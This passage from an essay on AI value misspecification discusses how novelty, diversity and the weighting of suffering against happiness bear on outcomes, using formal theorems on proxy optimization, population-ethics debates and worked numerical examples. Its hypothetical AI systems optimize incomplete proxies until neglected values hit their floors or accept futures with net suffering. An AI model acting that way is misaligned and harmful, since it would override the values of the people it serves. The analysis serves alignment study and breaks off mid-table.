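Yudkowsky had already explained what he means by boredom in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). He ranks it with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three human qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. But he doesn't want people to tire of everything they repeat. Breathing and obeying the laws of physics are both repetitive, yet nobody should want a change from either, because these very low-level processes have to repeat for anything more interesting to happen.

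Some very high-level activities are exempt from boredom too. If a scientist got tired of changing her beliefs to fit the evidence and decided to believe whatever she read on an internet forum, the novelty would not be worthwhile. Thinking keeps the same general form but still allows an enormous variety of thoughts.

Boredom properly applies between these levels, where an activity can teach something new. Replaying one level of a video game forever is boring in this sense, and changing the colour of a few pixels each time doesn't help. Yudkowsky roughly defines a novel thing as one with something learnable in it that earlier insights don't cover. This is his account of how boredom ought to work in the long run, and he expects the brain's actual mechanism to be cruder.

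A system could therefore give novelty the right weight but have the wrong concept of what counts as new. It might repaint Ruth's front door every morning and send her on the same walk. If it measured novelty by how unpredictable each image was, it would prefer a screen of random static to any film, although static contains nothing to learn. Yudkowsky describes imaginary aliens that make similar errors. Some count a new shade of pixel as a new game and so, by human standards, do the same thing forever. Others get bored so quickly that they never play one game long enough to get good at it.

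Humans may not share this idea of boredom either. In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether it was Yudkowsky's own concept rather than the human one. He wrote that many people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, and that when they do want something new, such as a car, they want it for status and don't expect to learn from it. Another commenter replied that these people's lives still change from year to year, and that they would find the sameness of a video game unbearable.

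Yudkowsky and Hanson could both be right. Hanson's examples suggest that many people put a low weight on learning new things, but none of the people he describes relives one identical day forever. If he is right about them, a system that imposed Yudkowsky's standard on everyone would itself be misweighted, because it would keep pressing new hobbies on people who were happy with bowling.

### A theorem about neglected values

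In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general result about what can happen to a value that a system leaves out. They describe the state of the world by *L* numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*L), one for each attribute that people care about. The true objective *U*(*s*) is continuous and rises with each attribute. Physical limits allow only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* is also continuous and rises with each attribute, so lowering any attribute makes room to raise another. Each attribute *i* also has a minimum value, *b*ᵢ.

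A robot pursues a proxy that counts only some of the attributes. The proxy is continuous and rises with each attribute it counts. The robot changes the world gradually, stays within the physical limits, and in the long run pushes the proxy as high as those limits allow.

**Theorem 1.** If the world settles in a state *s*\*, then *s*\*ₖ = *b*ₖ for every attribute *k* that the proxy leaves out.

Suppose an omitted attribute *k* is above its floor in *s*\*, the state where the robot has pushed the proxy as high as it can go. Lowering *k* by a small amount ε makes room to raise some counted attribute *j* by a small amount δ. The proxy ignores *k* and rises with *j*, so the new state scores higher than *s*\*, which is a contradiction.

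Theorem 1 doesn't imply that the outcome is bad, because an attribute's floor may be quite comfortable. The next theorem says when the outcome must be bad. For any level of utility *u*, let *G*(*u*) be the set of possible states worth at least that much:

*G*(*u*) = {*s* : *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}

**Theorem 2.** *G*(*u*) is compact for every *u* if and only if, for every *u*, every proxy that omits at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that if *b*ₖ < *B*, optimizing the proxy brings true utility down to *u* or lower.

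"Compact" here means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. In other words, changing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than *u*. (If the proxy can rise without limit, or the robot only approaches its maximum now and then, the theorem's exact statement uses limits to cover those cases.)

Compactness leads to the loss because a compact *G*(*u*) must contain a state with the highest proxy score. If the floor of *k* is low enough, the robot can start from that state, lower *k* and raise *j* as before. The new state scores higher on the proxy than every state in *G*(*u*), so a robot that fully maximizes the proxy has to leave *G*(*u*).

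Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's well-being, and *U* is the sum of the four. Physical limits keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers reward only revenue and engagement. In the paper's graphs, true utility rises at first and then falls below its starting level, which the paper attributes to Theorem 2.

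However, the limit as printed doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. It squares each attribute, so lowering diversity to −3 uses up as much of the limit as raising it to 3, and the system gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two attributes at zero. True utility is then 14.1, compared with a possible 20 when all four are at 5. Utility can still end below its starting level if it started above 14.1, but the system achieves 71% of the best possible value. This is equivalent to the case of square-root returns from Ruth's budget, since each attribute equals the square root of what the system spends on it.

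For an unlimited loss, lowering an attribute has to keep making room however far it falls. This happens if the limit is instead:

exp(*s*₁) + exp(*s*₂) + exp(*s*₃) + exp(*s*₄) ≤ 4

The best state now has all four attributes at zero, for a utility of 0. The robot instead raises the two rewarded attributes to about 0.7 each and drops the others to their floors. Utility is then about −18.6 if the floors are at −10 and about −198.6 if they are at −100. Returns here are logarithmic, as in the example of Ruth's budget, where leaving something out was also ruinous.

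The theorems apply only if the proxy gives the omitted attribute no weight at all, so neither covers a proxy that gives novelty even a millionth of its proper weight. For the mind without boredom, Theorem 1 predicts that novelty will fall to its minimum, a single experience repeated over and over. But novelty can't fall below zero, so Theorem 2 guarantees a terrible result only if life without novelty is terrible, which is a value judgment that the theorems don't settle.

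### Would a capable agent get bored anyway?

Even the prediction from Theorem 1 depends on novelty competing with the values the system does count. One reason to doubt this is that exploration helps with almost any goal. An agent that always repeated its first success would never find a better method, so it would be bad at science, engineering and most other things. A capable system should therefore develop something like boredom even if nobody builds it in. In the theorem's terms, lowering novelty would then leave less room for everything else.

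Yudkowsky answers that exploration is worth the effort only for a while. He imagines a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. At first it puts a lot of effort into finding better ways to gather resources and make paperclips. As improvements become rarer and smaller, it does less research and more production, repeating the best known method. Humans explore partly for the sake of exploring, which he thinks is an accident of their evolution.

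A simple model supports him. Suppose an agent has *T* moments left. In each one it can try a new experience, whose value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, or replay the best one so far, worth *m*. A new experience is worth 0.5 on average, so trying one costs *m* − 0.5. On average it also raises the best value by (1 − *m*)² ÷ 2, which the agent then enjoys in each of the remaining moments. Another try is therefore worthwhile only if:

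(*T* − 1) × (1 − *m*)² > 2*m* − 1

With a million moments left, the agent stops exploring once its best experience is within about 0.001 of the maximum. This takes about 1,000 tries. The agent then replays that experience for the other 99.9% of its existence. With a trillion moments left, it explores for about a millionth of its existence.

The result is less extreme if experiences can be arbitrarily good. If their values follow an exponential distribution, in which each additional unit of value makes an experience rarer by the same factor, the agent explores for about 8% of a future lasting a million moments, or about 4% of one lasting a trillion. Exploration takes up a steady share of a very long future only if extraordinary experiences are much more common than in this distribution.

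The model also assumes a fixed world with no rivals. An agent that faced intelligent opponents might have to keep inventing new strategies, and there may always be more mathematical problems that are useful to solve. But perfect play in simple games is often monotonous, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

But even endless exploration might not give anyone a varied life. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky imagines a civilization in which everyone plays the most exciting level of the most exciting video game ever found, while unconscious machines search for a better one. The civilization never stops exploring, but its citizens have the same experience every day. The objection gives good reason to expect research in such a future, but much less reason to expect new experiences for the beings whose lives are supposed to have value.

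### Would training leave novelty out?

The ideal agent in these arguments may have little in common with a trained AI system. Evolution made humans want novelty for its own sake because seeking it was useful. As Marklund and colleagues argued, AI training also tends to turn means into ends, so a system that gained from exploring during training might come to like it. It would then like the kinds of novelty that suited its training tasks. A coding system might enjoy trying new algorithms but not care whether Ruth's afternoons were all the same.

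Some alignment researchers doubt that training would produce a mind missing only this value. Deep learning instils a tendency roughly in proportion to the number of examples of it, and human writing is full of people who are bored, curious or eager for a change. It has practically no examples of someone with every human value except this one. These researchers also reject comparisons with evolution. Evolution shaped how human brains learn and had little direct influence on what adults end up wanting, whereas developers can directly reward or penalize what an AI system does.

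A language model is therefore very unlikely to lack the idea of boredom. But a model can understand an idea without giving it any weight in its choices, and current training is known to reduce variety. *Generative AI mode collapse* describes how language models lose much of their diversity and creativity after training on human preferences, so much that some refuse to write poetry that doesn't rhyme. In *Structure-Aware Diversity Pursuit as an AI Safety Strategy against Homogenization*, Rios-Sialer (2026) argues that this loss of diversity should be a primary concern in AI safety.

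Part of the cause is probably that raters usually compare one answer with another, which can't record the value of variety across many users' answers, even if nobody decided that variety was worthless. A rater may love a rhyming poem without knowing that a thousand other users got one much like it. The reward model then scores each poem separately, so a system gets the highest average score by always writing the kind that scores best. The planner made the same mistake with Ruth's afternoons.

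The parallel has limits. A model that writes similar poems for different users doesn't necessarily have a repetitive world as a goal, and the same model could explain clearly why Ruth needs a change. Developers can also measure the loss of variety and train against it. Still, this loss is a case of novelty getting too little weight in systems that learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

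### Is the replay bad, or only less good?

A hedonist, who thinks that only how experiences feel makes a life good or bad, might say that the mind without boredom has made no mistake. Its thousandth replay of the same experience feels exactly as good as the first. If that experience is the best one possible, any change would make things worse, and the human taste for novelty is an obstacle to happiness.

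A pluralist thinks that several things are good in themselves. *Complexity of value* quotes a list by the philosopher William Frankena of what many cultures seem to value for its own sake. The list includes "adventure and novelty", pleasure, knowledge, friendship, freedom and achievement. A replay could keep the pleasure and perhaps the beauty, but it would lose novelty and probably any growth in knowledge or achievement. A pluralist will therefore call it less good than a varied life. To call it nearly worthless, she also has to believe that the remaining goods count for little without the missing ones, for example because values multiply instead of adding up.

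Neither view makes the replay worse than nothing, since nobody in it suffers.

People's choices alone don't show whether they value novelty. Few would pay 100 times as much to see a film 100 times as to see it once, which looks like evidence that they do. But few would pay 100 times as much to save 100 strangers as to save one, and Yudkowsky calls that an error, known as *scope insensitivity*. The choices follow the same pattern, so something else has to explain why one reflects a value and the other a mistake. The usual explanation is that the hundredth stranger loses as much by dying as the first, whereas a film is worth only the enjoyment it gives, which fades. On that account, boredom is only a sign that the enjoyment has gone, and a mind whose enjoyment never faded would have no reason to stop watching.

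People also regret some of their boredom. A music lover may wish that a favourite piece still moved him as it did the first time, and might gladly give up his boredom with it. He would be less wise to give up all or nearly all of his boredom, because he might then spend his life on a single activity. The right weight on novelty could well be lower than the weight people give it now, but still above zero.

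Much of the disagreement comes from the difference between feeling bored and having a boring life. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, asks how people would live if superintelligent machines made human labour obsolete. In such a world, a drug or a small change to the brain could presumably remove the feeling of boredom easily. A hedonist would call that a cure, but a pluralist would say that it hid the problem, just as stopping Ruth from minding the locked door would.

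The philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could avoid boredom forever. As Mitchell-Yellin (2021) recounts, his example is Elena Makropulos, an opera character who has lived for 300 years at the biological age of 42. She is bored because everything that could happen and make sense to a woman of her character has already happened to her. If Williams is right, everyone would eventually run out of novelty, even in a future shaped by perfectly correct human values. They would then have to become someone else, put up with the boredom or remove it.

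## Whether losing one value loses everything

Whether a future without novelty would be nearly worthless depends on how values combine.

### Sums and products

If values add together, each contributes to the total regardless of the others. With five equally important goods, losing one removes 20% of the total. If values multiply, one good at zero brings the whole total to zero, however plentiful the other four are.

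Weights also work differently in sums and products. In a sum, a weight multiplies the amount of a good. Multiplying one factor of a product by a weight would scale every option's score by the same number and leave the ranking unchanged, so a weight in a product has to be an exponent on the amount.

Suppose an AI system divides a budget among five goods that should count equally, and the amount of each good is the square root of the spending on it. The system uses the right rule for combining the goods, whether that is adding or multiplying them, but gives one of them too little weight.

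| Weight on the fifth good, as a share of the right weight | Value kept if goods add | Value kept if goods multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 98% | 92% |
| 1/10 | 92% | 52% |
| 1/100 | 90% | 17% |
| 0 | 89% | 0% |

If total value is the sum of what the five goods contribute, leaving one out loses only 11% of it, because the system spends the money on the other four. If total value is the product of their contributions, leaving one out loses everything, as it did with logarithmic returns, but giving one good a tenth of its correct weight still leaves about half the value.

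### A test for sums

Multi-attribute utility theory, which Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out in a 1976 textbook, deals with choices that serve several aims at once. In this theory, the utilities of the separate goods can simply be added only under *additive independence*, which means that a person's preferences between gambles depend only on the chances of getting each good, not on which goods come together.

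Imagine two coin tosses that decide the future. In the first, heads brings both happiness and freedom, and tails brings neither. In the second, heads brings happiness without freedom, and tails brings freedom without happiness. Either toss gives a 50% chance of happiness and a 50% chance of freedom, so someone who adds the values of the two goods is indifferent between the tosses. Someone who multiplies them prefers the first, because the product in the second is always zero. Peter Fishburn's *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965) shows that if a person is indifferent between suitable pairs of gambles, her utility is a sum with one term for each good.

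There are also many cases in between. For two goods whose values *u*₁ and *u*₂ run from 0 to 1, a more general formula is:

*U* = *k*₁*u*₁ + *k*₂*u*₂ + (1 − *k*₁ − *k*₂)*u*₁*u*₂

Here *k*₁ is the value of having all of the first good and none of the second, and *k*₂ is the value of having all of the second and none of the first. If both are 0.5, the last term vanishes and the formula is a sum. If both are 0, it is a product. If both are 0.3, losing one good completely leaves 30% of the value. If both are 0.8, the goods partly replace each other, and losing one completely leaves 80% of the value.

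Keeney's *Multiplicative Utility Functions* (1974) gives conditions under which utility must be either a sum or a multiplicative formula of this kind. Each condition concerns trade-offs between two goods or gambles over one, so a decision maker can realistically check them. Keeney applied the method to a decision about Mexico City's airport that involved six aims. To find *k*₁ for happiness and freedom, a person would ask what chance of getting both rather than neither is as good as having happiness alone for certain. Officials know what noise and delays are like, but nobody has experienced a civilization with complete happiness and no freedom, so any answer would be largely a guess.

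### Wholes and their parts

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore argued that the value of a whole may bear no regular proportion to the sum of the values of its parts. He thought that a beautiful object nobody perceives has little or no value, and that merely being conscious may also have little value, but that being conscious of a beautiful object is very valuable. He called such wholes "organic".

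He distinguished a part of a valuable whole from a means to it. If the laws of nature were different, the same good might exist without its present means, but it could never exist without one of its parts. Yet the part may have no more value of its own than a means. This would explain why Yudkowsky's future in which minds make discoveries but nobody is conscious would be empty. Consciousness could be worth little alone and still be necessary for almost everything good. In the formula above, both *k*s would be close to zero and nearly all the value would come from the last term.

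Organic unities don't have to behave like products, though. Heathwood's encyclopedia entry *Organic Unities* (2013) discusses pleasure at someone else's suffering. The pleasure seems good and the suffering bad, but the combination seems at least as bad as the suffering alone. An ugly patch of colour can also make a painting more beautiful. We therefore can't use Moore's principle to work out how much worse things would be without a given value, since the answer may differ for every combination.

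Some philosophers apply the principle to variety within a life. They hold that a life of varied days is better than one that repeats a single day, even if every day is equally good. According to Heathwood, critics reply that variety may seem valuable only because people get bored without it.

Defenders of sums can also choose larger parts, giving value only to more complete states, such as being pleased by a particular fact, and not to pleasure itself. Pleasure at suffering then counts as one bad thing. *On the Nature, Existence and Significance of Organic Unities* also questions Moore's principle. But larger parts make the list of values longer. Ten goods form 45 pairs, and if each pair needed its own weight, a trained system would have many more weights to get wrong.

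### A scale on which paradise can score low

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that a single error could eliminate most of the future's value. Their essay is mainly about the choices of future societies, but much of it applies to any powerful decision maker. Their conclusions depend heavily on the scale they use to measure value.

On this scale, near-term extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future, one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, scores 1. The score of any other future comes from comparing it with a gamble between those two. A future scores 0.03 if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 3% chance of the best feasible future and a 97% chance of extinction. A future counts as "mostly great" if it scores at least 0.5, and as a "eutopia" if it scores at least 0.9.

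A future can score low and still be good to live in. "No Easy Eutopia" describes a "common-sense utopia" with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything harmless, with many cultures, no war and minimal suffering among animals and artificial minds. In one of its illustrations, this future scores only 0.0001 on a view that sets no limit to value. Its inhabitants would love it, but on that view it has lost 99.99% of the value it could have had. A system with slightly wrong weights might therefore produce Katja Grace's "wondrous utopia" and still lose nearly all achievable value.

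Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion is hard to accept. A guaranteed future that scores below 0.6 would be worse than a gamble with a 60% chance of the best feasible future and a 40% chance of extinction. Most people would surely choose the common-sense utopia over that gamble, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think this intuition is probably mistaken.

### Five factors

One argument treats the value of the future as a product of fairly independent factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. In its example, a future full of happy, free clones could fall far short of the ideal because it lacks diversity. A very diverse population of happy, engineered drones could also fall short, presumably because it lacks autonomy.

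For a rough calculation, they draw each factor at random between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, and multiply the results. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product of *N* factors averages 2 to the power −*N*, which is about 0.03 for five factors. With five factors, a future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034, and one better than 99.9% of them has a value of 0.48. If the best feasible future is worth 0.48, only about one future in 65 is worth at least half as much.

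When factors are multiplied, a single low one can cause most of the loss. A footnote in the collected edition of *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) lists the factors 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is 0.021. If the third factor were 1, the product would be 0.71.

These figures illustrate multiplication but are weak evidence of how good the future will be, because the draws are an assumption. If each of the five factors fell between 0.8 and 1, the average product would be 0.59. That range may better describe a system that learned every value roughly correctly, though with twenty such factors the average would fall to 0.12. The original figure also assumes that the factors are independent. If they all had to be equal, as they might be if a single cause determined how well each went, one random draw from the original range for all five would give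 an average product of 0.17, over five times the original figure.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also point out that most people since the invention of agriculture have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women or other grave wrongs, often without recognizing them as wrong. On many moral views, the present world also contains a catastrophe, such as the suffering of tens of billions of farmed animals each year. This is good evidence that a society can overlook a serious flaw, but weaker evidence that values multiply, because a large loss can also occur when they add. Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare the future to the life of a person who is doing well except for severe depression or chronic pain. That person's wellbeing may be much closer to the average than to that of the best lives. But an average life isn't worthless, so the comparison supports something between a sum and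 a product.

A comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, objects that if value depends on very many factors, fixing one achieves almost nothing, because the rest will still be wrong. If 100 random factors are multiplied together, perfecting one only doubles an average score of about 10⁻³⁰. The commenter therefore favors focusing on worlds where things tend to go right but a disaster could spoil them. The reply on behalf of the essay accepts the argument for 100 factors but says it may not hold for five. It adds that people could improve many factors together, or focus on worlds where only one is still wrong.

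### Two weights that could be wrong

Two of the possible errors that Moorhouse and MacAskill list are explicitly about trade-offs. The first is how to weigh happiness against suffering. Future decision makers might allow some suffering to continue, perhaps out of respect for autonomy. A future with 99 units of happiness for every unit of suffering is excellent if the two count equally, but worse than nothing if a unit of suffering should count 100 times as much as a unit of happiness.

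The other trade-off is between similarity and diversity. A future might consist almost entirely of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible. If diversity matters enough, such a future could lose almost all its value.

Most formal theories of population ethics, which compares populations of different sizes and levels of wellbeing, give this diversity no weight at all. Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), a draft by MacAskill, explains why with two imaginary worlds. In Variety, a vast number of very different people all have excellent lives. In Homogeneity, there are just as many people, but each is an exact copy of the best-off person in Variety. Most theories accept two principles that together make Homogeneity better:

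1. Making some people better off and nobody worse off improves a world. Raising everyone in Variety to the level of its best-off person would therefore be an improvement.
2. Two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of people at each level of wellbeing. The improved version of Variety is therefore exactly as good as Homogeneity.

MacAskill thinks Variety is better and that the theories are missing something. He considers whether variety matters only because it helps people learn, or because it is a sensible hedge against uncertainty about what is valuable, but neither explanation satisfies him. He suspects most people who could live for an enormous time would choose many wonderful experiences over endless repeats of the best one, even if they could never get bored. He also thinks Michelangelo's original *David* is worth more than any replica, and that each extra replica adds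 less value than the one before.

On MacAskill's proposed theory, the value of an experience depends partly on how many similar ones exist. The first copies count almost fully, but their combined value approaches a ceiling, so the best future spreads its resources over many kinds of experience. He says in his responses to comments on *The Saturation View* that this would make a eutopia a very narrow target. Even a future full of joyful and diverse human lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if it left out most other kinds of mind. On this theory, an AI system could give diversity the right weight and still lose most of the value because its concept of diversity was too narrow.

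One objection is that replacing Homogeneity with Variety benefits nobody and makes some people worse off. MacAskill replies that anyone who values art or nature for its own sake already accepts that a world can improve without benefiting any particular person. This is a fair reply to pluralists, but it won't persuade people who think only wellbeing matters.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* draws on Wilhelm von Humboldt and John Stuart Mill to make a different objection. It argues that people need variety to discover what is worth valuing. No planner can list the good lives in advance and score the future by how many of them are lived, because people have to find out what suits them by living. A planner that manufactured a suitable range of lives would therefore misunderstand why variety matters.

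If this is right, variety may not need a weight of its own. A system that cared about people's development and understood what causes it would protect variety as a means to it. But a planner might stop protecting variety once it believed it had found the best way to live, as Yudkowsky argued about exploration. The Cosmos Institute would presumably answer that no planner could ever be justified in believing that.

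### Demanding and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill's second argument, which doesn't depend on multiplication, is that most plausible moral views are "fussy", or demanding. On a fussy view, mostly great futures would be very unlikely (roughly, a chance of less than 1%) if people tried no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcomes. A view is "easygoing" to the extent that such futures would be common.

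On a *linear* view, value grows in proportion to resources. A civilization from Earth could reach an estimated 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. A mostly great future would also have to use its resources in almost exactly the right way, because the best uses are probably far better than the rest. One piece of evidence is a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

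Even if the target is narrow, a misweighted AI system might not miss it, because fussiness is defined for cases where no one seriously tries to hit the target. A system with the right values in slightly wrong proportions would search hard for something close to the best. On a linear view, the outcome depends on how good its choice is for each galaxy. If the system achieves 92% of the possible value in one galaxy, as Ruth's swapped weights did under square-root returns, it can achieve 92% in all of them. If it achieves 1% in each, it can't make up the loss by using more galaxies, since the best future would use them all too.

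Some views set an upper limit on value. If the limit applies to the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. The universe is so large, and probably contains so many other civilizations, that humanity can change the total only slightly. A curve that flattens out is still almost straight over a short stretch, so half of humanity's resources would produce almost half of the value humanity could add. These views are therefore fussy for the same reasons as linear ones.

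If the limit applies only to humanity's own contribution, and is low enough, a modest civilization could get close to it. What matters then is how the view combines goods, such as flourishing lives, with bads, such as lives of suffering. Write *g* for the amount of goods, *b* for the amount of bads and *f* for a function that flattens out:

separate counting: value = *f*(*g*) + *f*(−*b*)

joint counting: value = *f*(*g* − *b*)

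As an example, let *f*(*x*) = *x* / (1 + |*x*|). One unit of goods is a common-sense utopia around one star, and one unit of bads exactly cancels it. There are about 10²² stars within reach. The linear column gives the result as a share of what all those stars could produce.

| Goods | Bads | Linear | Separate | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | about 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | about 0 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
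| 10 | 1 | about 0 | 0.41 | 0.90 |
| 10²² | 1 | about 1 | just under 0.50 | about 1 |
| 10²⁰ | 0 | 0.01 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 10²² | 10¹⁶ | about 1 | about 0 | about 1 |
| 1,000,001 | 1,000,000 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.50 |

If goods and bads are counted separately, a single star's worth of bads among 10²² stars of goods keeps the future from being mostly great, because the goods are already near their limit and can't offset anything more. The same share of the world's present wealth, which the essay puts at $400 trillion, would be a few millionths of a cent.

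The fifth and sixth rows could result from different wrong weights. In the fifth, a system might undervalue novelty and get only 1% of the possible good from each star. This is a 99% loss on the linear view, but the future is still nearly perfect on both bounded views. In the sixth, the system might care too little about suffering and allow it to dominate around one star in a million. The loss is tiny on the linear view, provided that a bad star is only as bad as a good one is good. Separate counting reduces the score to almost nothing, while joint counting still leaves it high.

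Moorhouse and MacAskill find joint counting hard to believe because of cases like the last row. A million units of goods and a million of bads cancel out to a score of zero. Adding one utopia around one star then makes the future mostly great, though hardly anything about it has changed. Bads are also a problem for bounded views in general. If there is a limit to how bad things can get, adding enormous suffering to a world near that limit barely lowers its value. If there is no such limit, even a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, and the view may favour extinction.

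A comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* suggests multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. Settling one more star with happy people would then hardly change either factor, which avoids the sudden jump. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest view of this kind. The reply accepts that such a view avoids the jump but says it would probably still favour extinction if bads had no limit.

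People who are unsure which view is right might average the views' scores. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on each of two bounded ones, for an average of 0.53. This method assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view. When astronomers began to realize in the 1920s that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than they had thought, anyone averaging this way would have had to cut the unbounded view's influence on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider that absurd and prefer methods that give unbounded views more influence, though they don't claim to have settled how to compare such different theories.

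## When wrong weights cause suffering instead of emptiness

A future that contains suffering may still be worth having, depending on how much happiness it takes to make up for the suffering. An AI system that differs from people only on that question can bring about a future they consider worse than nothing, even though the system counts suffering as bad and never seeks it.

### The exchange-rate rule

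Suppose people weigh a unit of suffering three times as heavily as a unit of happiness, but an AI system weighs the two equally. The system can leave an empty planet alone or settle it in one of two ways.

| Plan | Happiness | Suffering | System's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 5 | 5 | −5 |
| Leave it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system chooses B. People would have chosen A, and they would rather have an empty planet than B.

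Call the amount of happiness that makes up for one unit of suffering the *exchange rate*, *r*. It is 1 for the system and 3 for people. A plan with *g* units of happiness and *b* units of suffering scores *g* − *r* × *b*, which is above zero only if *g* ÷ *b* is greater than *r*. Because the system can always leave the planet alone, it never chooses a plan whose ratio of happiness to suffering is below its own exchange rate. Its choice is therefore harmful when:

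system's rate < *g* ÷ *b* < people's rate

Plan B has a ratio of 2, which lies between 1 and 3. Plan A has a ratio of 4, so it is worth having by either standard.

A wrong weight can also lead to a worse choice without doing harm in this sense. Given a choice between a plan with 20 units of happiness and 6 of suffering and a plan with 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering, the system takes the first. People would give the first plan a score of 2 and the second a score of 7, so they lose five points but still get a future better than nothing.

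The opposite error, giving suffering too much weight, makes the system too cautious. If people weighed happiness and suffering equally and the system gave suffering three times as much weight as happiness, it would choose plan A, which people would score 3, over plan B, which they would score 5. With a high enough weight on suffering, it would leave every planet empty. That would waste a great deal, but this error can't lead the system to make an empty planet worse than if it had stayed empty.

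The ratio of happiness to suffering stays the same at any scale, so a system that settles ten planets by plan B does ten times the harm. A more capable system is more dangerous here because it can settle more planets. Marklund and colleagues likewise attribute the catastrophes in their model to extraordinary competence. (On a view that counts goods and bads separately and puts a ceiling only on the goods, growth alone can turn a good future into a harmful one.)

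Debates about *s-risks*, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, already use exchange rates of this kind. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues that preventing human extinction is good by a person's own values only if the ratio of happiness to suffering she expects in the future exceeds her exchange rate. In *Descriptive population ethics and its relevance for cause prioritization*, David Althaus calls her exchange rate the "N-ratio" and the ratio she expects the "E-ratio".

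The exchange rate between suffering and happiness can determine whether a future counts as good or harmful. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's examples, a future contains 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. That is far more misery than Earth has ever seen, but if the happiness and suffering are equally intense, only someone who gives suffering more than ten billion times the weight of happiness would call the future harmful overall.

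### How low the weight has to be

Suppose the system can now choose any amount of happiness, and that suffering rises with the square of that amount, so that 10 units of happiness bring 5 of suffering and 20 units bring 20. This might happen if the system settles the most comfortable places first and then moves on to harsher ones. If it gives suffering a weight of *w*, it expands until the next bit of happiness no longer outweighs the added suffering, which happens at 10 ÷ *w* units of happiness and 5 ÷ *w*² units of suffering.

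| System's weight on suffering (the right weight is 3) | Happiness | Suffering | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 1.67 |
| 2.7 | 3.7 | 0.7 | 1.65 |
| 1.5 | 6.7 | 2.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 5 | −5 |
| 0.3 | 33 | 56 | −133 |

The ratio of happiness to suffering in the chosen future is 2*w*, so that future is harmful if the system gives suffering less than half its proper weight. If suffering rose with the cube of happiness, the threshold would be a third of its proper weight.

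A 10% error in the weight loses only about 1% of the value, just as small errors did little harm in Ruth's budget. But if the weight is a tenth of what it should be, the outcome is 80 times as bad as the best outcome is good. Giving one of five equal goods a tenth of its right weight did far less damage, because the amount of a good can't fall below zero, while a neglected bad can keep growing until the system runs out of resources.

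These numbers depend on the assumption that more happiness requires more suffering. If the system could produce the same happiness without the suffering, even a tiny weight on avoiding suffering would make it do so.

### What rate do people have?

In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022) asked 5,776 lay people in nine experiments to judge imaginary populations. On average, participants weighed suffering more heavily than happiness. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* calls this a weak asymmetry, but argues that popular views still imply a priority on preventing futures with large numbers of miserable beings. Bruers, who reviewed the 2022 study for the Unjournal, thought the researchers had drawn their conclusion too quickly because the wording of the survey question may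 have biased the answers, and suggested asking it the other way round.

If the asymmetry is weak, a system that counts happiness and suffering equally is nearly right for the average person, and few futures have a ratio of happiness to suffering that falls between the system's rate and that person's. But the average can be low even if some people need much more happiness to make up for the same suffering.

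The guest commentary *Suicidal Compassion* (AI Frontiers, 2026) claims that many people involved in AI development are utilitarians, or lean heavily that way, and want to maximize pleasure minus suffering. Such people may see equal weights as correct. But their beliefs are only weak evidence about the weights in their systems, which also depend on training data and raters.

Knutsson questions whether anyone can do this arithmetic. Subtracting suffering from happiness requires a common scale on which Ann's happiness could be about twice the size of Ben's suffering. He notes that most people who consider the question reject measurement of that kind. Without such a scale, whether a mixed future is good overall is a subjective value judgment. A looser form of the rule still holds. A system does harm if it accepts a mixture of happiness and suffering that people judge to be worse than nothing,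 though they can no longer identify such mixtures by comparing two numbers.

### Which errors lead to which futures

Happiness and suffering are only two of the components a system can misweight. The table gives one possible future for each of ten errors, assuming the error is large and the system controls events.

| Component | Weight | Possible future | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Too low | Everyone repeats a few delightful days | Bleak | People enjoy themselves but never do anything new |
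| Autonomy | Too low | Machines choose everyone's home, work and friends | Bleak | Life is comfortable, but nobody directs their own |
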